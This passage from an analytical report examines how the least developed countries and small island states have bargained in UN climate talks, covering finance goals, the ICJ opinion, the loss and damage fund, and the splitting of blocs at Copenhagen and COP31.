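Least developed countries also gained a fund and help with planning. At COP7 in Marrakesh in 2001, governments created the Least Developed Countries Fund, to be run by the Global Environment Facility, an existing fund for environmental projects. Its first task was to pay for national adaptation programmes, in which each country listed its most urgent projects. The same conference set up an expert group to advise officials on writing the programmes. In Cancún in 2010, governments added a process for longer-term national adaptation plans.

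The timing suggests why other countries agreed. The United States had rejected the Kyoto Protocol earlier in 2001, and the European Union needed as many countries as possible to save it. A programme for the poorest states was an inexpensive way to win goodwill, and the UN had recognised least developed countries as a category since 1971, so nobody had to negotiate who qualified. The LDC Group had begun to negotiate as a bloc only shortly before, but it meant there was a clear group asking for the programme. Even if the group had been weaker, the UN category and the EU's need for support would probably have led to something similar.

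The special status was harder to defend in Paris. Ourbak and Magnan count five places where the agreement names small island and least developed states together, on emission cuts, finance, capacity building and reporting. Other developing countries wanted to be named as vulnerable too, as Colombia had before Cancún, and the islands resisted until the last hours, mainly to protect their preferential access to climate money. The islands were still named in the text and kept lighter reporting duties, but they did not get the special access to public grants for adaptation that they had asked for. The finance wording they obtained helped developing countries as a whole, although the Wilson Center's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement* lists simplified procedures for obtaining funds among the results that met the islands' concerns.

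### The court

The most recent gain came outside the climate talks, which require consensus. Any state can ask the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, and the Assembly can decide by a majority vote. Law students from several Pacific island states proposed the idea, and Vanuatu's government took it up and gathered a core group of 18 countries, including Bangladesh, Germany and New Zealand. In March 2023 the Assembly asked the court what duties states have to protect the climate and what the legal consequences are if they breach them. More than 130 states sponsored the request, and no one called for a vote.

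The court replied unanimously on 23 July 2025 that states have legal obligations to protect the environment from greenhouse gas emissions. Depending on the circumstances, a state that breaches them may have to stop the wrongful conduct, guarantee that it will not happen again and make full reparation, according to a UN News report on allAfrica (2026). The judges rejected the argument of several large emitters that the climate treaties contained all the relevant duties. They found that general international law also applies, so a country that leaves the Paris Agreement, as the United States did in January 2026, still has obligations. They also described 1.5°C as the primary temperature goal that the parties to Paris had agreed, and said that governments do not have complete freedom over how ambitious their national pledges should be.

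That was a stronger reading of the 1.5°C goal than the wording won in 2015 seemed to support. The court was more cautious about compensation, because a claimant must still show a sufficiently direct and certain link between a state's wrongful act and the damage. Its opinion is also advisory, so it is not legally binding.

Vanuatu then returned to the General Assembly for a resolution to follow up the opinion. Its February 2026 draft demanded full climate compensation, according to PINA's *Vanuatu introduces draft UN resolution on ICJ demanding full climate compensation* (2026). Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) reported that the United States campaigned against the resolution and pressed Vanuatu to withdraw it. On 20 May, after an intense discussion and several proposed amendments, the Assembly adopted it by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. UN News listed its main provisions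 as taking all possible steps to avoid significant harm to the climate, keeping existing pledges, cooperating in good faith and protecting human rights.

Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against, and 28 states abstained. Internazionale read the result as a sign of American isolation, since the campaign won over only a handful of oil-producing and authoritarian states. That reading leaves out the abstentions, and Liberia and Yemen are both least developed countries. Still, a state with about 300,000 people won the Assembly vote despite a much stronger opponent's campaign against it.

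The magazine expected no immediate practical effect from the vote, but courts have begun to use the opinion. A Dutch court cited it in ruling that the Netherlands was doing too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. In November, Vanuatu insisted that the opinion must guide COP31 in Turkey, according to PINA's *ICJ Advisory Opinion must guide COP31* (2026). COPs decide by consensus, so the opinion's opponents can again block decisions there.

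This gain is easier to trace to a vulnerable state than the other three, but it is also the hardest to credit to a bloc. AOSIS supported the campaign, but Vanuatu led it, with a coalition formed for the purpose that included rich countries. Germany and New Zealand could support a question to the court without giving up much, since neither knew what the judges would say.

### Did the gains bind anybody?

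Sceptics argue that the blocs won texts because those texts required little of powerful states, which granted words, committees and seats but refused whatever would have obliged them to cut emissions or pay. These states agreed to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C, and accepted loss and damage without liability and a fund without compulsory contributions. *A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) describes a target that began in politics, was adopted by governments as an aspiration and was then endorsed by the IPCC. It argues that this apparently unreachable figure became the reference point for climate action because of how climate science and climate politics had come to depend on each other.

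The sceptics are right about the pattern, but if the words were worthless, it is hard to see why Saudi Arabia fought over a temperature figure for years or why the United States insisted on paragraph 51. Governments behaved as though a phrase might harm their interests later, and the court's use of the 1.5°C goal suggests that they had reason to.

The phrase's influence can also be traced to national policy. In the Paris decision, governments invited the IPCC to report on 1.5°C, which addressed the shortage of research that had hampered the expert dialogue. In 2018 the panel found that holding warming to 1.5°C would require net zero carbon dioxide emissions by around 2050, about two decades earlier than for 2°C. The British government then asked its official climate advisers what this meant for the country. They recommended net zero by 2050, and in 2019 Parliament made that the legal target,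 replacing an 80% cut. Fletcher and Hare make a much broader claim, that the 1.5°C limit and the Paris net zero goal have together shaped nearly all climate goals since, including the global target of tripling renewable energy.

Gebreyes argues more broadly that shared rules, reviews and collective pressure have shifted the path of emissions by making it politically damaging for governments to do nothing. He works for the International Institute for Environment and Development, which has long supported the LDC Group, and he concedes that emissions are not falling fast enough. Projections of warming this century have improved. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projected about 2.8°C under current policies, compared with 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement.

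It is difficult to say how much of that improvement the agreement caused, and harder still to estimate the vulnerable states' share. Solar panels and batteries became far cheaper over the same decade, largely because of industrial policy in China and earlier subsidies in Europe, and countries would have bought many of them without any treaty. The 1.5°C goal changed the law in at least one major country, Britain, but few governments have been as willing to let official advisers set their targets.

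Fletcher and Hare expect warming to pass the 1.5°C goal by the early 2030s without urgent action. In September 2026, after UNEP published a report on exceeding the limit, AOSIS's *Countries Cannot Walk Away From 1.5C* (2026) urged governments to keep any overshoot as small and short as possible and bring temperatures back down. AOSIS now bases its argument on the court's opinion as well as the Paris Agreement.

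## How much money have their financing demands brought?

In 2024 developing countries received $136.7 billion in climate finance from richer ones, including private money that public funds helped to raise. Climate finance covers cutting emissions, adapting to a warmer climate, and loss and damage. The vulnerable blocs have asked for much more, in grants rather than loans, with a share reserved for the poorest countries and the islands.

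| Money for | What developing countries asked for | What governments agreed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All climate action, to 2025 | 0.5–1% of rich countries' national income a year | $100bn a year by 2020 | First met in 2022; $136.7bn in 2024 |
| All climate action, after 2025 | $1.3tn a year, with at least $220bn for least developed countries and $39bn for small islands | $300bn a year by 2035, a call to reach $1.3tn, no minimum shares | Donors' public pledges down from about $40bn to $11.7bn a year |
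| Adaptation | $120bn a year in grants by 2030 | Double the 2019 level by 2025, then "at least triple" by 2035 | $34.7bn in 2024; $120bn figure undecided |
| Adaptation Fund | At least $300m a year (the fund's own target) | Voluntary pledges | $50.2m pledged at COP31 |
| Loss and damage fund | At least $100bn a year by 2030 | Voluntary pledges, no target | About $800m pledged, $2.8bn requested, nothing paid out |

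### The $100 billion promise

The $100 billion figure came from the donors. In 2008 the G77 and China had asked rich countries for 0.5 to 1% of their national income each year on top of existing aid, or roughly $200 billion to $400 billion. Britain's prime minister, Gordon Brown, proposed about $100 billion a year in June 2009. Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, backed the number at Copenhagen that December, provided that large developing countries let others check their emission cuts. Governments set 2020 as the deadline and later extended the goal to 2025.

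Developed countries met their goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance two years late. *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026), from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, puts the total at $115.9 billion for 2022, the first year above the goal, and $132.8 billion for 2023. The 2024 total includes $30.5 billion of private investment.

Critics object mainly to what goes into the count. A loan enters it at full face value, although the borrower has to pay it back. The benefit of a cheap loan is much smaller:

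benefit to the borrower = amount lent − present value of all repayments

Suppose a government that would otherwise pay 5% interest borrows $100 million at 2% for ten years and repays the principal at the end. Discounted at 5%, its repayments are worth about $77 million today, so the lender has in effect given it $23 million. The climate finance total still rises by $100 million. A $100 million loan at 5% would add just as much to the total but give the borrower nothing on this measure.

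Oxfam, which counts only the grant element of loans and marks down projects with a weak link to climate, estimated the true value for 2022 at $28 billion to $35 billion, under a third of the official figure. The dispute dates to at least 2015, when India's finance ministry rejected an OECD estimate of $57 billion a year and said the only hard number was $2.2 billion, the amount special climate funds had paid out. The campaign group 350.org also said the official figures were overstated in *New OECD figures show climate finance reaching $136.7bn in 2024* (2026).

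Donors can fairly point out that the Copenhagen text did not exclude loans and said the money would come from "a wide variety of sources, public and private". A loan also makes sense for a solar farm that will earn an income, but much less for a sea wall or for rebuilding a school after a flood. In the Philippines, loans made up 88.72% of a $1.96 billion portfolio for climate and disaster risk, according to Eco-Business' *Philippines seeks adaptation grants at COP31*.

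Loans also help explain where the money goes, since lenders prefer countries that can repay. Low-income countries got $9.6 billion in 2024, down from $11.1 billion in 2022. Their 2024 share was 7% of the total, compared with 39% for lower-middle-income countries, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. Rich countries kept their promise late, and the countries with the strongest moral claim to the money gained little from it.

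### The fight in Baku

The LDC Group and AOSIS tried to fix this at COP29 in Baku, Azerbaijan, in November 2024, where governments had to agree on a successor to the $100 billion goal. Developing countries together asked for $1.3 trillion a year. Of that, the LDC Group wanted at least $220 billion for its members and AOSIS wanted at least $39 billion for small islands.

Those two minimum shares total $259 billion, a fifth of $1.3 trillion. On 22 November, the last scheduled day, the Azerbaijani presidency proposed $250 billion for all developing countries, less than the two shares combined. With so little on offer, other developing countries had no reason to support reserved shares, because the money would have come out of their own funding.

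The next day, delegates from both groups walked out of a meeting with the presidency. Cedric Schuster of Samoa, who chaired AOSIS, told reporters that the islands had come for a fair deal and did not feel heard. The delegates soon returned, and in the early hours of 24 November the conference adopted a goal of $300 billion a year by 2035. India then objected from the floor.

The walkout probably did not win the extra $50 billion, since reports that the rich countries would accept $300 billion were already circulating that day. It also did not win the minimum shares. The two groups could leave the room, but they had no good alternative to a deal in Baku, which bargaining theory treats as a weak position. Donald Trump had won the US election earlier that month, so a year's delay would very likely have brought a lower offer.

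They did get a commitment to at least triple the yearly payments from the UN climate funds by 2030, compared with 2022. The $1.3 trillion was kept too, but it commits nobody in particular. It is a call on "all actors" to work towards a sum that Thwaites (2026), in *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31*, describes as a total for all international climate finance, public and private.

The $300 billion goal is a smaller increase than it looks. Reaching it in 2035 requires growth of about 7.4% a year from the 2024 total, slower than the average rise between 2022 and 2024. At 3% inflation, $300 billion in 2035 will buy what about $223 billion bought in 2025. The new goal also lets donors count more kinds of money. Even so, rich countries' own multi-year pledges have fallen from about $40 billion a year, mostly for the years up to 2025, to $11.7 billion for the next few years. Gabbatiss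 (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, calculated the $11.7 billion figure from a tracker kept by campaign groups.

That fall is in announced funding rather than spending. Germany, France and Japan had not yet published new plans and may still contribute a lot. Direct public finance has also made up only about a third of the total in recent years. But only five countries had made new multi-year pledges, and Britain, the only large donor among them, is halving its contribution.

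### Adaptation

Adaptation attracts less money than emission cuts because it seldom earns a return. At COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, developed countries promised to double their adaptation finance by 2025. They had provided $18.8 billion in 2019, the baseline year, and most people read the target as roughly $40 billion. They provided $28.9 billion in 2022 and $34.7 billion in 2024. To meet the target, they needed to add another $5.8 billion in 2025, a year of heavy aid cuts. The final figure will not be available until 2027.

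At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, with that goal about to expire, the LDC Group proposed replacing it with a tripling of grant-based adaptation finance to at least $120 billion by 2030. The small islands, the African Group and some Latin American countries backed the proposal, and the Brazilian presidency included it in its first draft.

Gabbatiss (2025), in *Why COP30's 'tripling adaptation finance' target is less ambitious than it seems*, described how the tripling target later changed. Negotiators moved the date to 2035, deleted 2025 as the baseline year, and placed the target "in the context of" the Baku goal, which lets donors count private investment and contributions from richer developing countries. They also dropped the demand for grants.

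Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2035 costs developing countries about $200 billion over the decade, assuming that finance rises in a straight line from $40 billion in 2025. The missing baseline matters almost as much, because tripling the 2019 level gives $56 billion, tripling the 2024 level gives $104 billion, and tripling the Glasgow target gives $120 billion. An analyst at the World Resources Institute, a think tank, told Gabbatiss that the text's reference to Glasgow points to the highest figure, and called the wording "obviously deliberately" vague. Her institute estimates that more than a quarter of the $120 billion could come from sources that the Glasgow goal did not count.

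At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, developing countries tried and failed to settle the $120 billion figure. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) lists the indecision among their main complaints. The conference's proposed overall pact also failed, and even its last draft contained no new commitments of public finance, according to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *COP31* (2026). Developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035, according to a UN Environment Programme estimate reported in Global Issues' *'The world is not ready'* (2026). Even a full tripling would cover at most 29% of that.

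The Adaptation Fund, a smaller UN fund that dates from 2001, aims to raise at least $300 million a year but missed that target in 2023, 2024 and 2025 (Thwaites, 2026, *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker*). At COP31 in Antalya it raised $50.2 million, a sixth of the target. Spain gave more than half, and Germany, Ireland, Belgium, Portugal and Estonia gave the rest. The United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy and Australia pledged nothing (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31's Adaptation Fund receives lackluster support from wealthy nations*).

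### The loss and damage fund

The newest fund, for loss and damage, has the widest gap between what developing countries asked for and what donors have promised. In 2023, when governments designed it, developing countries wanted it to handle at least $100 billion a year by 2030. By November 2026, donors had promised about $800 million in total, according to B.T.'s *Historisk fond til klimaerstatninger kan blive tømt næste år* (2026), a Danish report from the conference. PINA's *Loss and damage fund for vulnerable nations 'close to US$400 million'* (2025) gave a figure of about half that in October 2025, which is probably what donors had paid in by then.

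The fund set aside $250 million for its start-up phase and opened its first call for proposals at COP30. Countries asked for $2.8 billion, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest *Climate Loss And Damage Fund Exists, But The Money Doesn't* (2026). That is eleven times the amount set aside and more than three times the total donors have ever pledged. By mid-November 2026 the fund had paid out nothing. It expected to begin payments in 2027, and could run out of money immediately.

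The fund's first real test came in late August 2026, when a mountainside collapsed in Nepal and floods swept down the Bhote Koshi valley. A Nepali negotiator told the Danish reporter that 1,400 people had died and more than 5,000 were missing. Nepal asked the fund for $20 million, the most a country can request at one time in the start-up phase. Carbon Brief's *Nepal's $20m 'loss-and-damage' claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026) implies that the floods cost nearly $2.9 billion, about as much as all the requests in the fund's first call combined.

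The fund's board held an extraordinary meeting and provisionally set aside $21.6 million to pilot taking requests outside the normal schedule. This made Nepal the first country promised support. At COP31, the Arab Group and the Philippines wanted the conference to tell the board to develop a standing procedure for rapid payments. The European Union called this "micro-managing", and the chairs dropped the explicit wording.

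The argument over who pays was harder. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) describes how the text changed between drafts. It was published by the Third World Network, a research and campaign group that sides with developing countries. The LDC Group supported a paragraph calling on developed countries to provide "new substantial, predictable and grant-based contributions". The next version named no payer and only recognised the importance of "adequate and predictable resources". Negotiators then deleted that wording too, and the exhausted delegations accepted the result in overtime on 22 November.

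### The donors' case

Experts told Gabbatiss that tight budgets, global conflict and the rise of the far right all make it harder for donor governments to pledge new money. Aid is the main source of their public climate finance, and in June 2025 the OECD projected that total development aid would fall by 9 to 17% that year, after a 9% drop in 2024. The United States, once among the five largest climate donors, has withdrawn altogether.

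Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, the German Green party's foundation, replies that the money exists and that governments choose how to distribute it. It blames the industrialised countries, led by the European Union, for refusing to negotiate seriously in Antalya. Both can be true, since a finance minister may face a real limit on spending and still prefer to cut the part of the budget whose beneficiaries cannot vote.

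The older donors also object that the convention's 1992 list of countries that must pay leaves out China and the Gulf states. They say that a system based on ability to pay should change as countries' wealth changes. A Gulf state's pledge gives their argument some support. When the loss and damage fund opened in 2023, the United Arab Emirates pledged $100 million, as much as Germany and far more than the $17.5 million from the United States. In Baku, China's vice-premier said that his country had provided and mobilised about $24.5 billion for other developing countries since 2016.

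The LDC Group and AOSIS have less to lose from a longer list of donors than the big emerging economies do, because money from Beijing or Abu Dhabi is as useful to a poor country as money from Berlin. But they do have reason to fear the agreement governments reached in Baku, which keeps contributions from richer developing countries voluntary while counting them towards the $300 billion. If China reports money it was already giving, the reported total rises and the old donors need to provide less, but no country receives more money.

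### Why some promises held better than others

No court can order a particular government to pay a particular sum under any of these goals. The goals differ in how easily an outsider can tell that a government has failed.

The Glasgow pledge to double adaptation finance was the most specific of the large promises. It had a starting figure, a final year and a defined group of payers, and it counted only public money from those countries. Adaptation finance rose by 85% in five years. The $100 billion goal had a number and a date, but donors had not agreed on what counted or on each donor's share. Each government could therefore blame the others for missing the date and dispute the totals. Campaigners could still measure donors against the goal every year, and donors did eventually pass it. The loss and damage fund has no target and no named payers, so a country can give nothing without breaking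 a promise.

Precision only partly explains payment, because donors accept exact terms when they already expect to pay. Lina Yassin, an adviser to the LDC Group, told Gabbatiss that her side wanted a clear number and a clear baseline year so that it could hold providers accountable. Donors evidently understood the purpose of such terms, and by 2025 they were no longer willing to agree to them.

Fixed dates for raising money seem to help. The Green Climate Fund, the largest UN climate fund, collects pledges every four years, in rounds where donors announce their sums together. It approved more than $3 billion in 2026, according to *GCF financing tops USD 3 billion for consecutive record year* (Green Climate Fund, 2026). The Adaptation Fund takes pledges at any time and has to appeal for them at every COP. The comparison is imperfect because the Green Climate Fund also pays for emission cuts,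 which donors like to finance. Fixed dates also don't make pledges binding. In 2025 the United States cancelled $4 billion it had pledged to the Green Climate Fund. In Antalya, the fund announced the first pledge to its next round, from Solomon Islands, one of the poorest countries in the Pacific (Green Climate Fund, 2026).

An automatic source of income avoids the need for appeals. The Adaptation Fund receives 2% of the proceeds of carbon trading under the Kyoto Protocol, which has brought in $222 million, more than four times what governments pledged to it in Antalya. It will also receive 5% from the carbon market under the Paris Agreement. This income depends on the price and volume of trade, but donor countries' parliaments do not have to approve it each year.

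Board seats do not raise money, but they influence where it goes. The Green Climate Fund reserves half of its adaptation money for least developed countries, small islands and African states. The loss and damage fund reserves at least half of its start-up money for least developed countries and small islands, and it pays in grants. The same groups could not get minimum shares like these in Baku. A reserved share within a fund costs donors nothing extra, and the groups have seats from which to defend it, whereas a reserved share of all climate finance would have limited how each rich country spent its own aid budget. So far the blocs have won their best terms in the funds that hold the least money.

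## How have the blocs been divided or co-opted?

The LDC Group and AOSIS walked out together in Baku and returned together. At other conferences, some members have signed agreements that others rejected, and critics have called the signatories sell-outs. That criticism is sometimes fair, but members of a bloc also split for legitimate reasons.

Co-optation means winning over a bloc's members or leaders with benefits or status, so that the bloc drops or weakens its common demand. In a compromise, the bloc decides as a group to give up part of its demand in exchange for something its members will share. Members may also disagree without being offered any reward, because they want different things. For example, an island that sells oil and one that is losing land to the sea can disagree about fossil fuels.

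Telling these apart means asking whether the member would have taken the same position without the private benefit. Governments seldom admit to such trades, so the evidence is usually indirect.

| Evidence | Co-optation | Compromise | Difference of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the member took its position | After an offer or a threat | When the bloc agreed to the trade | Before anyone offered anything |
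| Who benefits | That member or its leader | The whole bloc | Whoever wanted that outcome all along |
| Who approved it | The member alone, often in private | The bloc, by its usual procedure | The member alone, in the open |
| What happens to the common demand | The others can no longer win it | The bloc exchanges part of it | The bloc never fully shared it |

Timing matters most. A government may accept money for doing what it meant to do anyway, so a payment alone proves little.

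### The price of splitting a bloc

In the earlier bargaining example, a full deal was worth 100, of which the powerful states got 65 and the bloc got 35. If the bloc has ten equal members, each gets 3.5, compared with 1 if there is no deal.

Suppose the powerful states can make a separate deal worth 85 to them, but they need four members of the bloc to sign it so that it looks legitimate. They offer each of the four 4. The four accept because 4 is more than 3.5, and the powerful states still come out ahead.

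| | Full deal | Separate deal |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful states | 65 | 69 |
| Four members who sign | 14 (3.5 each) | 16 (4 each) |
| Six members left out | 21 (3.5 each) | 6 (1 each) |
| Total | 100 | 91 |

The ten members together lose 13, of which the powerful states gain only 4. The other 9 goes to no one because the separate deal is worse overall.

The powerful states could offer the four members up to 5 each before the full deal became better for the powerful states. If they could use only those four, the other six could outbid them by giving up 1 each, which would leave the six with 2.5 each. This defence fails if any four members will do, because the bloc would need at least 50 to make every possible group of four refuse, and it has 35.

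A bloc is safer when the separate deal needs more signatures. If it needs six, the powerful states can offer each signatory at most 3.3 (20 divided by six), which is too little to make anyone leave. A bloc is also safer when members who leave would lose help and goodwill at later talks. A member that expects to lose more than 1.5 this way will turn down even an offer of 5.

The powerful states can profit from the plan without carrying it out. If their outside option in the bargaining rises from 40 to 69, the bloc gets only 20.5 even if all ten members stay.

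### Copenhagen, 2009 and 2010

On the last day of the Copenhagen conference, leaders of more than two dozen countries worked on a text in a side room. The group included the Maldives, Ethiopia and Bangladesh, as well as Grenada, which chaired AOSIS, and Lesotho, which chaired the LDC Group. President Barack Obama then settled the final terms with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, and announced the deal to the press before most delegations had seen it.

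The leaders wrote benefits for these groups into the accord. Rich countries promised about $30 billion for 2010 to 2012, with adaptation money going first to least developed countries, small islands and Africa. When the full conference debated the text that night, speakers for AOSIS and the LDC Group supported it. Tuvalu, a member of both, objected, as did Bolivia, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan. Tuvalu's negotiator, Ian Fry, compared the money to "thirty pieces of silver". The conference only took note of the accord, so each government had to decide afterwards whether to join it.

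The United States and the European Union spent the next months collecting signatures. In December 2010 the *Guardian* published American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks had obtained. According to one, Connie Hedegaard, the EU's climate commissioner, told an American envoy in February that the AOSIS countries "could be our best allies" because they needed financing. According to another, she and Michael Froman, a White House adviser, discussed the need to "neutralize, co-opt or marginalize" unhelpful countries such as Venezuela and Bolivia.

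That same February, the Maldives' ambassador-designate to Washington asked the deputy climate envoy, Jonathan Pershing, for "tangible assistance". He said other countries would then see "the advantages to be gained by compliance". He mentioned projects worth about $50 million, and Pershing encouraged him to supply examples and costs.

President Mohamed Nasheed had already backed the accord in Copenhagen, two months before the request. The timing suggests that his government compromised first and asked for a reward later, rather than selling its support. The Maldives also kept campaigning for 1.5°C. The cable is better evidence that both sides expected a payment to one supporter to influence others.

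The case of Ethiopia's prime minister, Meles Zenawi, is harder to judge. He led the African Union's new committee of heads of state on climate change, which was supposed to give the continent a single position. Days before the conference ended, he appeared in Paris with the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, and proposed sums far below what African negotiators were asking for. Campaigners accused him of selling Africa short. His figures, $10 billion a year at first and $100 billion a year by 2020, were close to those in the accord, so he may only have judged accurately what donors would promise. But he had moved ahead of the negotiators he was meant to lead, and his standing with Western leaders rose as a result, a benefit much harder to trace than money.

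The United States also punished opponents of the Copenhagen Accord. In April 2010 the *Washington Post* reported that the State Department had denied Bolivia $3 million and Ecuador $2.5 million in climate aid after neither had joined. Todd Stern, the chief American climate envoy, said that money promised under the accord would generally go to countries that wanted to be part of it.

This defence has some merit, since governments often give aid under an agreement to the countries that accept it. But the accord had no official standing under the convention, which already obliged rich countries to help developing ones. The threat failed with the two governments it was aimed at. Its effect on the others is impossible to measure, because many governments had their own reasons to join, including the promised $30 billion.

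### Paris, 2015

Vulnerable states joined the High Ambition Coalition on better terms because the Marshall Islands had helped to organise it. When the coalition went public in Paris, it called for a legally binding agreement, a long-term goal in line with the science, reviews every five years and a common system for tracking progress.

The coalition could unite vulnerable states with the European Union and the United States because its demands left out the subjects on which they disagreed, such as finance, compensation and the special status of Africa. By accepting a narrower platform, the islands gained powerful allies for the 1.5°C target. AOSIS separately gave way on liability, as Washington had demanded.

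Rich countries also offered some private benefits. On 8 December the European Union announced an alliance with 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific states and €475 million for climate action in those states up to 2020. A week earlier Obama had met island leaders and announced $30 million for climate risk insurance. China's deputy negotiator, Liu Zhenmin, dismissed the coalition as a performance.

AOSIS had demanded 1.5°C for seven years by the time of Paris, so it is difficult to argue that the money changed its position. Paris was a compromise for the islands, whose own negotiators agreed to give up part of one demand to win part of another.

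African states gained less. Observers cited in *Understanding the African Group of Negotiators in the multilateral negotiations* (2024) judge that the Paris Agreement was politically least fair to the African Group and other developing regions. They complain that its provisions on adaptation are weak, that it doesn't mention Africa's special circumstances, and that it ended any claim for loss and damage. The last complaint is overstated if, as most lawyers think, states can still bring claims in court.

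The African Group's demands met resistance from other developing countries as well as rich ones. Before Paris, the group proposed a numerical global goal on adaptation, tied to what adaptation would cost. Mexico and AILAC, the Latin American group, wanted an aspirational goal instead, and governments agreed on one without a number. The developing countries disagreed about what to ask for, and nobody had to buy off either side.

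### Antalya, 2026

COP31 was the first conference since Copenhagen to end without an overarching decision. Its Turkish and Australian presidency had proposed one, called the Antalya Pact. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) describes a final draft in which governments would have reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal, aimed for electricity to supply 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035, and backed a vast expansion of carbon capture. The draft did not mention the "transition away from fossil fuels" that governments had agreed at COP28 in Dubai in 2023. Oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, along with Russia, had blocked that wording, according to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026).

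In the closing session on 22 November, Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, refused the pact on behalf of the European Union. Panama and several islands also refused it. The Marshall Islands' envoy, Kathy Jetnil-Kijiner, said her country would not accept an outcome that "threatens our future" (The Local, *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31*, 2026). The pact had a short version under the convention and a longer one under the Paris Agreement, and the Marshall Islands would not join the Paris text (Ganivatu, *Marshall Islands refuses to join consensus at COP31*, 2026).

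AOSIS as a group also found the text inadequate. EcoPortal's *Los estados insulares dan por insuficiente el texto de la COP31* (2026) reported the group's view that the text did not guarantee its members' survival. But the members disagreed over whether to block the text.

Chatterjee and Kung (2026) give the most detailed account of the split within AOSIS and the LDC Group in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network. On the evening of 21 November, the European Union and a few members of the two blocs, under the banner of the High Ambition Coalition, told the presidency that they would reject any outcome without a roadmap for leaving fossil fuels. Other negotiators from the same blocs then joined the Like-Minded Developing Countries and the Arab Group in asking for a text containing only what had consensus. One negotiator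 warned the presidency not to assume that a group agreed with the roadmap just because some of its members had come with the Europeans.

Chatterjee and Kung blame the collapse largely on the European Union. They write that many developing countries were willing to adopt the pact even though it was weak on finance, and that the Union's threat to walk out prevented consensus. The Union's commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, did tell reporters on the Saturday that he would accept either a good deal or none.

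The Union described its refusal as a defence of earlier agreements. O'Brien and Hoekstra warned in a joint declaration against letting consensus sink to the lowest common denominator or the self-interest of a few hijack the process, as paraphrased in The Dublin Channel's *EU leaders reject COP31 draft over fossil fuel omission*. The Commission later said the outcome would have put the Paris Agreement at stake, according to The Brussels Times' *EU rejects COP31 decision, citing failure to address science and fossil fuels* (2026). Britain objected that the text "moves us backwards on the science" (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *UK Government position on COP31 Outcome*, 2026).

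Carbon Brief reports, without assigning blame, that the European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected the pact, while many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on finance.

People disagree about who was to blame largely because they choose different starting points. If the starting point is the draft on the table, the European Union and its allies blocked a deal, but if it is the 2023 Dubai decision, Saudi Arabia and its allies blocked the repetition of something they had already accepted. Both sides used the power to block agreement that the consensus rule gave them, and both the Union's threat and the oil exporters' refusal were brinkmanship.

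The two camps also disagreed about their numbers. European Parliament Research writes that more than 130 parties refused the text. Jen Iris Allan, who was in the hall, explains in The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026) that around 130 countries had signed a letter asking for the outcome to reflect the Dubai commitment, and that far fewer objected to the pact. The record she cites lists the objectors as the European Union, Panama, Vanuatu, Belize, the Marshall Islands, Norway and a few others. It lists Britain as giving a warning, although Wingate's *UK objects to final Cop31 deal* (2026) reported a formal objection.

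Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries that did not support the roadmap. With 197 governments in the talks, 130 on one side and more than 100 on the other would put over 30 in both camps. Some of them may have signed a letter about Dubai without wanting a roadmap, and others may belong to a group whose members disagreed.

The evidence suggests that the vulnerable states that blocked the pact did so because their interests differed. A year earlier, at COP30, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu, Tuvalu, Fiji, Micronesia, Nepal, Cambodia and Panama were already among 24 countries planning a phase-out of fossil fuels under Colombia's leadership, according to Drilled's *COP30 wrap*, so they did not need European persuasion in Antalya. Chatterjee and Kung's unnamed sources say that the Union used a "threatening tone" with one developing country. This would be important if it changed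 that country's position, but they name neither the country nor any consequence. The Commission did sign a €25 million contribution to the loss and damage fund during the conference, but any vulnerable country can apply to that fund, whichever side it took.

Those who would have accepted the text had their own interests in oil and gas. Senegal and Mozambique are least developed countries that have begun exporting gas, and Guyana, an AOSIS member, has become a major oil producer. One developing-country negotiator complained that Europe was turning to Africa for gas while asking others to give up fossil fuels.

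According to Allan, the African Group could support the texts but objected to parts of them, chiefly the vague wording on adaptation finance. The conference president, Murat Kurum, cut off Ghana's environment minister, Zanetor Agyeman-Rawlings, about a minute into the group's statement. When the Arab Group took the floor, the European delegation walked out to brief the press, and its explanation, given alongside vulnerable island countries, reached the cameras first. The EU needed only a handful of members of AOSIS and the LDC Group, not the whole blocs, to keep the dispute from looking like one between rich and poor countries.

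### Belonging to several blocs

Overlapping membership made the blocs easier to divide. About three quarters of the LDC Group's members are African, and most of the rest are Asian countries or islands. They agree on finance but not on fossil fuels. The group includes both members of the African Group, which was willing to accept the pact, and Tuvalu, whose minister called fossil fuel language a red line.

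A state that belongs to several blocs also risks less by breaking with one bloc's position, because it can still speak through another. Outsiders can pick the bloc or members whose view suits them and present it as the view of vulnerable countries.

Developing countries are also divided over special status. The African Group has long sought recognition of Africa's "special needs and special circumstances", which would put its members on a similar footing to small islands and least developed countries. Other regions in the G77 want that status too. *Understanding the African Group of Negotiators* cites research by Nicholas Chan concluding that the African demand has divided developing countries. African states already on the UN's list of least developed countries would also gain less from it than Egypt, Nigeria or South Africa.

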